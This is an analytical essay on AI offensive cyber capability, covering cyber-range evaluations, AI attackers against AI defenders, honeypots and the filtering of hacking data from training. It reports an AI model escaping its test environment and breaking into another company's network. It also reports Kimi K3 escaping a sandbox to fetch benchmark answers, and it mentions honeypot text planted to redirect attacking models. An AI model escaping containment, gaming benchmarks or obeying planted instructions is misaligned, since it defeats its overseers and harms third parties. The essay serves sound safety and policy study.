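| Credential access: obtaining logins | Where systems keep them | How people choose and share passwords | Which logins are decoys |
| Privilege escalation: gaining more powers | Flaws and careless settings | Little | Which changes raise an alert |
| Lateral movement: reaching other machines | Which machines trust each other | Who normally logs in where | What passes for ordinary activity |
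| Objective: typically control of the network | How the central systems work | Little | How fast the defenders can cut off access |

An attacker needs system knowledge at every stage. Knowledge of staff matters most for getting in, and an attacker who has a suitable flaw can often do without it. (It doesn't fit neatly into the four kinds of knowledge, since an employee who opens a false invoice is neither a designer nor, usually, a defender. The employee becomes a defender by reporting it.)

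You can take any of these steps without knowledge of the opponent, but you may then lose the access you gained. The last column matters only if someone is watching.

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a much more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, based on observations of real attacks. It groups techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve, such as obtaining logins or reaching other machines, and does not assume a fixed order. Hiding from defenders is a separate group because it can accompany anything else the attacker does.

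### The best route, with and without a defender

There are two common formal models of this kind of planning. One is the *attack graph*, a map of the positions an attacker could hold, such as "administrator on the mail server". Lines between positions stand for possible steps, and each line is labelled with the effort it takes or its probability of success. Planning then means finding the best path, which standard algorithms can do even on large maps. Nothing on the map has aims of its own, so the attacker is like the traveller with the rocks and the cobras in the section on technical and strategic knowledge.

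In a *security game*, the attacker decides where to go, and the defender, who can't guard everything, decides what to watch.

Suppose an attacker wants to reach a company's database and can go through either the mail server or the backup server. Each route takes two steps. The defender has one analyst, who can watch one route and stops 75% of the attacks on it that would otherwise have succeeded.

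| Route | Chance of success if unwatched | Chance if the analyst watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.18 |
| Backup server | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12 |

Without the analyst, the mail server is the attacker's best route. If the analyst always watches the mail server, the backup server becomes better, at 0.48 versus 0.18 for the mail server. But if the defender expects the attacker to switch and moves the analyst to the backup server, the mail server is best again, so each side can exploit any fixed choice the other makes.

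The defender's solution is to choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the analyst watches the mail server. The attacker has no reason to prefer either route when

0.72 (1 − 0.75*q*) = 0.48 (1 − 0.75(1 − *q*))

which gives *q* = 2/3 and a success rate of 0.36 on both routes. A similar calculation for the attacker gives a 40% chance of taking the mail server and a 60% chance of taking the backup server. So the attacker should usually take the technically worse route, because the analyst is more likely to be on the other one.

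The attacker can work out the 0.36 knowing only the numbers and that the defender wants to stop the attack. An attacker who randomises in this way succeeds 36% of the time whatever the analyst does. If the analyst always watches the mail server, an attacker who knows this succeeds 48% of the time, and if the analyst always watches the backup server, 72%. In this example, knowing the opponent therefore adds between 12 and 36 percentage points against a predictable defender, but nothing against one who randomises properly.

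Some defences don't turn path search into a game. An automatic alarm that is always on the mail server only changes a number on the attack graph from 0.72 to 0.18. But the graph doesn't capture a defender who acts on what they expect the attacker to do, or one who discovers the attacker halfway and resets every password, which removes lines from the graph while the attack is still under way.

### A 32-step attack with no defender

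Most of the evidence on AI models comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a widely used range called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database.

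The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides into nine milestones. According to TechInformed, the main stages begin with reconnaissance and flaws in web applications, then move on to stolen logins and lateral movement. Later stages require the model to reverse engineer software and tamper with the system that builds and distributes the company's programs. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

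The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, its follow-up *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and a joint assessment with its American counterpart, CAISI, which published it in 2026. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models.

| Model | Completed the attack | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
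| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

No defender was active in any of these tests. The range also had no defensive software, setting off alerts carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route open. The range was therefore an attack graph that the model had to discover as it went. The results are good evidence that models can chain many technical steps together, but the tests did not cover anything in the last column of the table of stages.

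The lack of a defender may also affect how scores grow with the computing budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off. Some of the extra computing presumably goes into trying more things. With an attentive defender, each extra attempt would be another chance to get caught, so the same budget might produce less progress.

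### Zero Energy: better locks, but still nobody on guard

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses some of these limits. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separately administered parts for the office, systems management and research, and the model has to take control of the research part. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route.

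According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The models got in by forming hypotheses about the protected services, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how this work drew on network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. These are all kinds of system knowledge. The models were also lucky that a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

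Zero Energy had endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks suspicious activity on each machine, but it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to incidents. Endpoint protection resembles the mitigations described earlier because its makers thought about attackers beforehand, and an attacker can then study what they built. A security team with 15 hours to notice something odd could do much more, such as disconnecting the research network or asking an employee whether a login was theirs. AISI had said after its Mythos Preview test that it wanted ranges with real-time incident response, but Zero Energy doesn't include it.

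A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three other ranges that are also better secured than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model from which Moonshot had cut hacking data, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

Other tests come a little closer to measuring whether a model can stay unnoticed. Irregular includes evasion among its smaller challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in that set at least once. On the company's end-to-end attack scenarios, which require a model to adapt and recover from failures, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an earlier study, could alter their attack code to get past a machine's defences, but they still left warning signals. A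 model can get past a filter and still be noticed, since a blocked first attempt may be enough to alert someone.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could harden machines, look for intruders and respond to them during the attack.

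| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two test networks, with 6 and 30 machines | All targets captured | None captured, with the best defensive set-up |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines taken | None taken |
| Company scenario | 11 of 13 machines taken | 45% fewer taken, at a third of the speed |

An active defender clearly makes a large difference, but it's less clear that much of the difference comes from one side understanding the other. The defenders also repaired weaknesses, and their first round of repairs on the test networks took between 3 and 15 minutes. Repairing a flaw removes a line from the attack graph, and a defender can do that without any idea of what the attacker is thinking.

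Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeated the company scenario with a smaller model as the defender. This model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it lacked the technical competence to respond effectively. It failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker again took 11 of 13 machines.

The complete successes on the test networks came from the best of several set-ups in a small number of scenarios, so they do not show that defenders generally have the advantage. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended at the same time in hacking contests, with no statistically significant difference in their success at each.

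A defender can also learn how attackers behave without a theory of what they believe. The agents in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) learned by trial and error from two million simulated steps, with various attacker strategies, entry points and network layouts. Such an agent acquires something closer to a table of situations and suitable responses. An attacker could presumably learn about typical defenders in the same way, much as reverse engineers learn typical bugs without studying programmers.

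### Decoys and human attackers

Deception is a harder test of opponent knowledge because it depends on what the attacker believes. Legitimate users have no reason to use a honeypot (a fake machine) or a canary credential (a fake login), so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

The largest experiment on human attackers is the Tularosa Study, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues described in 2019. More than 130 professional penetration testers attacked simulated networks over two days, and some of the networks contained decoys. The researchers warned some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception. A warning on a network without decoys can affect attackers only through their beliefs, because it doesn't change the machines. The researchers later found that behaviour changed most when decoys were present and attackers had been warned. This suggests that decoys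 can both catch careless attackers and make attackers doubt real machines.

The study helped motivate ReSCIND, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, to hinder attackers by exploiting their cognitive biases. One of its projects, GAMBiT, had skilled professionals attack a simulated company network for two eight-hour days. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 of them, 16 of whom faced a version with "triggers" meant to provoke such biases. Before the attack, everyone took four short psychological tests: one of reflective thinking, one of appetite for risk, and two of resistance to the way a choice is worded. A language model then sorted the alerts from a network monitor into eleven ATT&CK categories.

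Reconnaissance made up 71% of the 1,964 recorded actions. People who scored higher on reflective thinking did less reconnaissance and more lateral movement (moving between machines). When scores were one standard deviation higher, the ratio of lateral movement to reconnaissance was 2.3 times as high. Neither the triggers nor expertise significantly affected the choice of techniques.

These figures need some caution because the counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumes. Kim and colleagues say this makes their tests conservative, but it normally makes false positives more likely. After the usual rough correction, which divides each effect's test statistic by the square root of 3.64 (about 1.9), none of the twelve individual effects they report is significant at the 5% level. The overall connections with reflective thinking and with one of the two wording tests remain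 significant.

The data also contain little about what attackers believe about defenders. None of the four tests measures this, and the monitor could only record actions that set off an alert, so the data omit the participants' most successful attempts to avoid detection. If Kim and colleagues' finding holds up, attackers' habits of thought affect how they attack. Defenders could use that knowledge of their opponents, but the finding doesn't show that attackers need a similar understanding of defenders.

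### Decoys and AI attackers

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested small language models on a mock service that held protected records. In the first trial, the service exposed a real key by mistake and also contained several decoys. The model took the real key and never touched the decoys. It may not have recognized them as decoys, since it had no reason to look further once it had the real key.

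The main experiment put the bait where the real key had been:

| Version of the service | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed key replaced by a fake one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from removing the key, while the fake key let the defender identify the attacker. In a later trial, a legitimate AI agent that already had a valid key also used the fake one and lost its access, so the rule that only intruders touch decoys may not hold for software agents. The models were far smaller than the leading ones and were tested on only one target, so a stronger model might well behave differently.

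Telling an AI attacker about decoy systems (honeypots) seems to make a large difference. *Rouxii* (2026) tested an attacker whose instructions included information about honeypots, and concluded that how well deception works depends sharply on whether the attacker has that information. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the attacker correctly identified freely available honeypots in 97% of cases when given specific clues about what to look for, compared with 19% without them.

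This looks like the reverse of the Tularosa result, where a warning made decoys more effective, but the attackers were given different information. The human testers heard only that there might be deception, so they had reason to doubt everything and no way to settle the doubt. The AI attacker received clues for telling fake machines from real ones. Those clues are mostly system knowledge, since they concern how particular honeypot software differs from what it imitates. Knowing that a defender might set a trap is opponent knowledge, but it can be conveyed in one sentence.

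Defenders can change their traps. *Say Shibboleth* describes one system that adds fake files and services during an attack, according to what the attacker has done so far. Another generates a series of false responses that build on each other. Against these systems, a fixed list of clues may not work for long, and the attacker has to consider why a convenient file has just appeared. Some honeypots contain hidden text meant to give the attacking model new instructions. This relies on the defender's knowledge of how the attacking model works, and developers have been training models to resist such instructions.

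### Deception as the centre of cyber conflict

Scholars of strategy have a broader argument for treating hacking as knowledge of an opponent. Gartzke and Lindsay argued in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that cyber operations depend on deception. An army can force its way into a city, but an attacker can enter a computer only if the target's own systems allow it. A victim who discovers the intrusion can disconnect the machine or fix the flaw that allowed it. Defenders can also use deception, for instance by planting false information for the attacker to steal.

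Maschmeyer reached a related conclusion in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which compares cyber operations to older forms of subversion such as infiltration by spies. Improving an operation's speed, the strength of its effect or the attacker's control over it tends to make the other two worse. Secret preparation takes time, and a hurried or ambitious operation is more likely to fail or be discovered. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets explains why few states manage to build an effective military cyber force. Besides exploits, they need skilled people, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that can hold these together, and Smeets considers the people most important.

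If this view is right, a model that could exploit any program would still lack much of what a serious operation requires. The Mandiant intruder is a small example, since the exploit worked but set off thousands of alerts.

The first of two good replies is that AI may supply some of the organisation. Just Security observes that attackers are often limited by a shortage of skilled operators, who must plan an operation and adapt it as it unfolds. GPT-6.2 Astra, at $168 for a median run, could remove part of that shortage. Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence and so has an interest in the subject, describes a July 2026 incident, not planned by any military organisation, in which an AI model escaped from its test environment, found new vulnerabilities and broke into another company's live network.

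The other reply is that in many intrusions, no defender is paying attention. Some operators, for instance, still hadn't patched Heartbleed weeks after its disclosure. RAND's researchers saw one AI model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in, and they warn that the same could happen to organisations that don't fully clean up after an incident.

In the example with two servers, suppose an attacker can choose among many companies, only some of which have an analyst, and every analyst watches the mail server. If *w* is the share of companies with an analyst, attacks through the mail server have an average success rate of 0.72 − 0.54*w*, while attacks through the backup server still have a rate of 0.48. The mail server remains the better route as long as *w* is below 4/9, or about 44%. Below that share, an attacker who has never thought about defenders makes the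 same choice as one who has studied them. But an attacker who has to get into one particular ministry can't rely on this average, because the defenders there may have been expecting an attack for years.

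## Code models without offensive security

A model that can write software but never learned to attack it would suit nearly everyone except attackers. Coding is one of the main things people pay AI companies for, and few users ask for a working exploit. Whether developers can build such a model depends on what hacking consists of. If it is mostly special facts and tricks, developers can remove those and still have a model that programs well, but a model that keeps its programming skill will also keep much of its ability to hack if hacking is mostly that skill used for an unusual purpose.

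### Ben Moshe's proposal

Shay Ben Moshe, who has a background in cybersecurity, proposed keeping offensive security and knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon out of the training data of the most advanced models. He expected the filtering to be fairly easy, since a small language model could learn to recognise the relevant documents. The first column below lists the material he had in mind. The other two columns, which are not his, relate it to the four kinds of knowledge and to the people who might miss it if it were removed.

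| Material to exclude | Knowledge it mostly contains | Who else might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of particular flaws and exploits, including every CVE entry | System | Anyone deciding which updates are urgent |
| Classes of flaw, where a text treats them as vulnerabilities | System and designer | Every programmer, to some extent |
| Mitigations such as stack cookies | System | People who write compilers and operating systems |
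| Exploitation techniques | System | People who design mitigations |
| Tools such as fuzzers | System | Software testers |
| Code that attackers often target, such as Linux's network code (debatable) | System and specification | Its maintainers |
| Technical details of real attacks (debatable) | System and opponent | Security teams |

Every row contains system knowledge, but only the last contains opponent knowledge, and Ben Moshe was unsure about including that row. His proposal therefore in effect treats hacking as a technical subject.

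He argued that this material is narrow and self-contained. Most legitimate users never need it, so a model without it should be about as useful for everything else, and developers would have little reason to insist on keeping it. Penetration testers, scientists and militaries could train specialised models of their own. The filter could also miss some documents and still work, because models at the time needed many examples to learn something.

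Ben Moshe hoped filtering would reduce two risks. A criminal who wanted help with hacking would have to train a model or retrain someone else's, which takes money and expertise. A misaligned model would also find it harder to break out of the systems that contain it. Constantin reports that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. Ben Moshe did not claim that filtering would solve alignment or do much against a superintelligent AI.

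### Does secure programming require knowledge of attacks?

Critics objected that a model without knowledge of attacks will write insecure code. If people put that code on the internet without a careful review, criminals can take over the machines that run it and use them to attack others. Ideally, users would switch to another tool when the model warned them that it can't write secure code, but people in a hurry tend to assume that such warnings don't apply to them. A model that can't program at all might be safer, since it would never produce a program that only seems to work.

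Ben Moshe replied that writing safe code and attacking code take different knowledge. Programmers should know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, and he agreed that this material should probably stay in, at least for models that write code. But most programmers never deal with mitigations, because compilers and operating systems apply them automatically, and they have no use for exploitation techniques. They also don't need a list of last year's vulnerabilities, which is useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install updates.

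For exploit development, this seems right. A programmer who knew only the rule "check every length that comes from outside" could have avoided Heartbleed without knowing how to extract a private key from a server's memory.

It is less convincing about finding flaws. The same rule applies to other people's code, so anyone who can check their own program for a missing length check can also check OpenSSL. Ben Moshe's concession also removes part of his list, because the common mistakes that programmers should know about are more or less the classes of flaw in the second row. So even a filter that works perfectly would probably leave a model that can still find many flaws but is bad at exploiting them. That might be quite a good outcome, since defenders mainly need to find flaws and fix them.

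The other worry is that a capable model could reinvent whatever the filter removed. The first people to exploit memory errors had no textbook on the subject, and a model that understands how programs use memory could in principle work out the same techniques. Ben Moshe accepted this, but thought a model would have to either learn very quickly from material it found while working or invent the techniques without knowing what mitigations people had built. He expected both abilities to arrive later than other dangers, in which case filtering would give safety researchers more time. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not specifically train to hack, suggests that filtering may not have given them much. But Mythos Preview had presumably read a great deal about hacking, so it doesn't test the proposal.

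### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the filter

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, comes much closer to a test. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this improvement to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses more selected material. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, although including security tasks in reinforcement learning is fairly close to doing so.

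For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept ordinary coding. It compared the result with a version trained the same way with the security material left in.

The test, an in-house benchmark called xdev-bench-hard, uses real vulnerabilities. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) lists some of the targets, including the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and the JavaScript engine JavaScriptCore. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code on an isolated machine and retrieve a secret string as proof. Mitigations are switched on, and there is no strict limit on time or the length of the model's output. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in three attempts.

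| Model | Solved | Failed | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with filtering (released) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without filtering | 90.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 |

There are several reasonable ways to describe the effect, and they give different impressions. Without filtering, the new training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Filtering took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. But points are harder to gain near 100%, so it may be fairer to use log-odds, the logarithm of the last column. The share that filtering took back is then

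[ln(90.5/9.5) − ln(81.0/19.0)] / [ln(90.5/9.5) − ln(33.3/66.7)] = 0.80/2.95 ≈ 0.27

or about a quarter. You could also say that filtering doubled the number of failures, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

Allowing three attempts also makes the effect look smaller. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, which is unrealistic, the scores would correspond to 13% per attempt for K3, 43% for the filtered model and 54% for the unfiltered one. That last difference would matter more to an attacker with only one chance than to one who can keep trying. On any of these measures, however, the released model is far better at writing exploits than K3.

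The difference could also be partly luck. These scores all fit a test with 21 tasks, of which the three models solved 7, 17 and 19. The 85.7% that Moonshot reports for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, would be 18 tasks. If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks with filtering, and two models of equal ability could easily differ by that much. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the scores and would make the evidence somewhat stronger.

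### What the filter left in

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, with much more computing used in the later stages. The filter covered mid-training and reinforcement learning, but not the text K3 had already learned from in pretraining. K3.1 Pro is therefore not a full test of Ben Moshe's proposal, which was to exclude the material from training altogether.

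It also makes the improvement over K3 harder to interpret. The filtered model scored 47.7 points higher than K3, although Moonshot had removed security material from the stages that separate the two. Moonshot also made other large changes, running reinforcement learning jointly across hundreds of kinds of task and improving the systems that support it. Antipov reports Moonshot's view that progress in programming, bug-finding and carrying out long sequences of actions makes a model better at hacking even without further training in hacking.

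Alternatively, the model may have already known a lot about hacking from pretraining, and the new training made it better at using that knowledge. Someone who has read about exploits for years may only start to succeed after becoming a more patient and careful programmer. Under either explanation, filtering only the later stages of training would not be enough. Filtering from the beginning could still work well if the model was mostly using older knowledge, but it would achieve much less if the model was building the skill out of general ability. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train a large model from scratch twice, with and without the security material, which would be very expensive.

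Moonshot says the filtered model kept its general coding skills. The model's score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, is consistent with this. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. But Terminal-Bench checks whether an agent completes its tasks, so a good score doesn't refute the objection about insecure code.

Moonshot had the fairly modest stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. A filter that lowers the model's score by 9.5 points can serve Moonshot's aim, since the released model also scored below V4.1-Flash, but anyone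 who downloads the weights still gets a very capable exploit writer.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on offensive tasks. It later found K3.1 Pro comparable to June's Claude Mythos 5 on three of its simulated networks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. If filtering had seriously reduced K3.1 Pro's ability, you might expect the model to have fallen further behind, though AISI did not test the unfiltered version.

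### A good coder that could not finish an exploit

Kimi K3 is the best evidence for the other side. It was clearly strong at programming when Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. The model's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists a score of 67.3 on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model scored close to Western models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks in general.

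Its results on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, were very different. A model earns credit on ExploitBench for progress through successive stages: reaching the faulty code and reproducing the crash, gaining the ability to read and write memory freely, taking control of which instructions run next, and executing arbitrary code. The scores below come from the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

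| Model | Score | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, on average | 76.2% | About 20 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |

The testers switched off the US models' external safeguards, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so refusals don't explain the gap. K3 showed a similar weakness on the 32-step simulated attack, which it completed once in ten attempts. It could program nearly as well as the leading models on many tests but could not finish a single V8 exploit, which suggests that programming skill does not automatically bring exploit skill.

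Despite scoring 0 out of 41, K3 was evidently able to write some exploits, because it solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own test, which also required arbitrary code execution. The zero could also be partly chance, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would get that score about one time in twenty. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved several shorter challenges in browser exploitation and memory corruption but had no confirmed successes in open-ended research on real targets. Irregular thinks the gap between K3 and the leading models lies less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long tasks.

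Differences in reliability could account for a large gap in exploit success. If an exploit takes 20 steps and all of them have to work, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 36% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time would finish about 1%. On shorter coding tasks, or tasks where the model can see and repair its mistakes, the two models might look fairly similar. So K3 could have failed at exploits without lacking any knowledge specific to hacking.

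### Did K3 learn from a censored teacher?

The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven skills might come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to train K3. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced questions about attacks, so the answers available for training would include a lot of good programming and very little exploitation.

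If this is what happened, K3 is an accidental experiment in domain restriction that worked much better than Moonshot's deliberate attempt. That would be encouraging for Ben Moshe. But The Decoder offers this only as a possible explanation, and it depends on an accusation about K3's training. As support, The Decoder points out that the US models showed their full hacking ability only with the safeguards off, but that would be true whether or not anyone had copied their answers.

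Two other facts count against it. According to The Decoder's article on the release of the weights, K3 was also far behind the leading models in mathematics, and filters against hacking would not explain that. Chinese models had trailed American ones at hacking since at least early 2025, so K3's weakness may need no special explanation.

The later model, K3.1 Pro, makes the theory even less plausible. Moonshot removed attack examples from K3.1 Pro's further training, so if a lack of them had held K3 back, K3.1 Pro should have stayed weak. Instead, its score on the in-house test rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. This is not conclusive, because the in-house test and ExploitBench use different targets, and K3.1 Pro could do well on one and badly on the other. But the result fits better with Irregular's view that K3 mostly needed to become more reliable.

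### Why biology was easier to filter

Filtering worked considerably better in *Deep Ignorance*, the study of biological threats whose pretraining and filtering Kyle O'Brien led. He and his colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. When they tested the models in a format that did not let them compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of further training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

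O'Brien and his colleagues suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering works well against knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but poorly against propensities that require no precise knowledge, such as a tendency to use toxic language. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour.

Exploit writing fits neither category well. It is not a propensity, and although it requires precise facts, such as how a program arranges its memory, a model can find many of them by reading the code and running it. Trying out an idea on a program takes seconds and costs almost nothing. By contrast, a model that has never read about a particular virus experiment can't work out by reasoning which mutations turned up in it, and repeating the experiment would take a laboratory.

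In the biology study, the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An attacker who has a copy of the target can always give a model similar help, because the program itself contains much of the information the model needs. Moonshot's test even supplied the source code. The model still has to know or invent exploitation techniques, which the program doesn't describe, but filtering the training data can't remove the information in the program.

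The comparison between biology and hacking is far from clean, since almost everything else differed too:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.9 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Stages filtered | All of pretraining, including a final phase similar to mid-training | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Main test | Factual questions, without reference material | Practical tasks, with source code and three attempts |
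| Result of filtering | Close to chance in one format | 81.0% instead of 90.5% |

Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. A small model that knew nothing about exploits would probably also score close to chance on factual questions about them, and a very large model trained without text on dangerous biology might reconstruct some of it from ordinary biology and chemistry. But the difference between looking up a fact and examining a program would remain even if both studies were repeated with models of the same size, so biology would probably still be easier to restrict.

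### Putting the knowledge back

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that the paper had been too optimistic. He said that filtering does stop a model from learning a subject but isn't enough for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them on the missing material or supply it while the model is in use. He worried that companies would treat filtering as a robust solution. Moonshot's results seemed fairly weak to him, but he noted that the headline of Baptista's article said only that the company had curbed the model's hacking ability.

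O'Brien had changed his mind about one argument. *Deep Ignorance* has a footnote playing down attacks in which the model looks things up, because a person with the same search tool could do that without a model. This made sense when models mostly answered questions. By 2026, he was using AI agents around the clock to run his own experiments, although he can program well himself. An agent that can act on what it reads offers an attacker much more than a search engine does. He urged open-weight developers to invest in methods that prevent a model from relearning a subject or reasoning about it from supplied documents.

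Retraining is also likely to be easier for hacking than for biology. *Deep Ignorance* notes that good training material may be an attacker's main difficulty, since the documents and questions the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to get. Much of the material for hacking is public. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 337,000 CVE records as of March 2026, with about 248 new vulnerabilities a day. Other public archives contain exploits for many of these vulnerabilities. These records and exploits are the documents in the first row of Ben Moshe's list, and they remain on the internet even if a developer removes them from a model's training data.

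Chen and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Cisco, used such records to fine-tune an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They cleaned up the vulnerability descriptions and paired them with published exploits. The quality scores of the model's draft exploits rose by more than 42.5%, and with a simple method of rejecting poor drafts the model rivalled some proprietary ones. Another language model graded the drafts on eight criteria, so higher scores need not mean that more of the exploits work. The result is good evidence that curated examples help, but Chen and colleagues started with an ordinary, unfiltered model, so it doesn't show how much work it would take to undo Moonshot's filter.

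K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many parameters as their model, so retraining it takes far more hardware, which would deter a casual criminal but hardly a government. Retraining may also restore little ability. Reversing the filter's effect would recover at most 9.5 points on Moonshot's test, and many attackers would not bother to retrain the model for that.

Developers could try to slow relearning by training a model to be worse at a subject during pretraining, as well as leaving the subject out of its ordinary training text. Glarou and Jaggi tested this in 2026, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They set aside the most medical fifth of their training text and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one suppression step, which adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then simulated an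 attack by fine-tuning each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up, in tokens | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
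| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 times |

In the smallest models, suppression only tripled the amount of text an attacker needed, so the method seems to become more effective as models grow. It would be good news if this continued, but the largest model here is thousands of times smaller than K3.1 Pro. The absolute amounts are also small. At roughly three words for every four tokens, 2.09 million tokens is about sixteen ordinary books, and an attacker needed less than one book's worth of text to overcome filtering alone.

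This looks hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood training on 300 million tokens. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the training tokens a filtered model needed to predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered model, which it may do by learning the vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about particular facts, which take longer to learn. Neither measure is quite right for exploit writing, which should be judged by whether the attack works.

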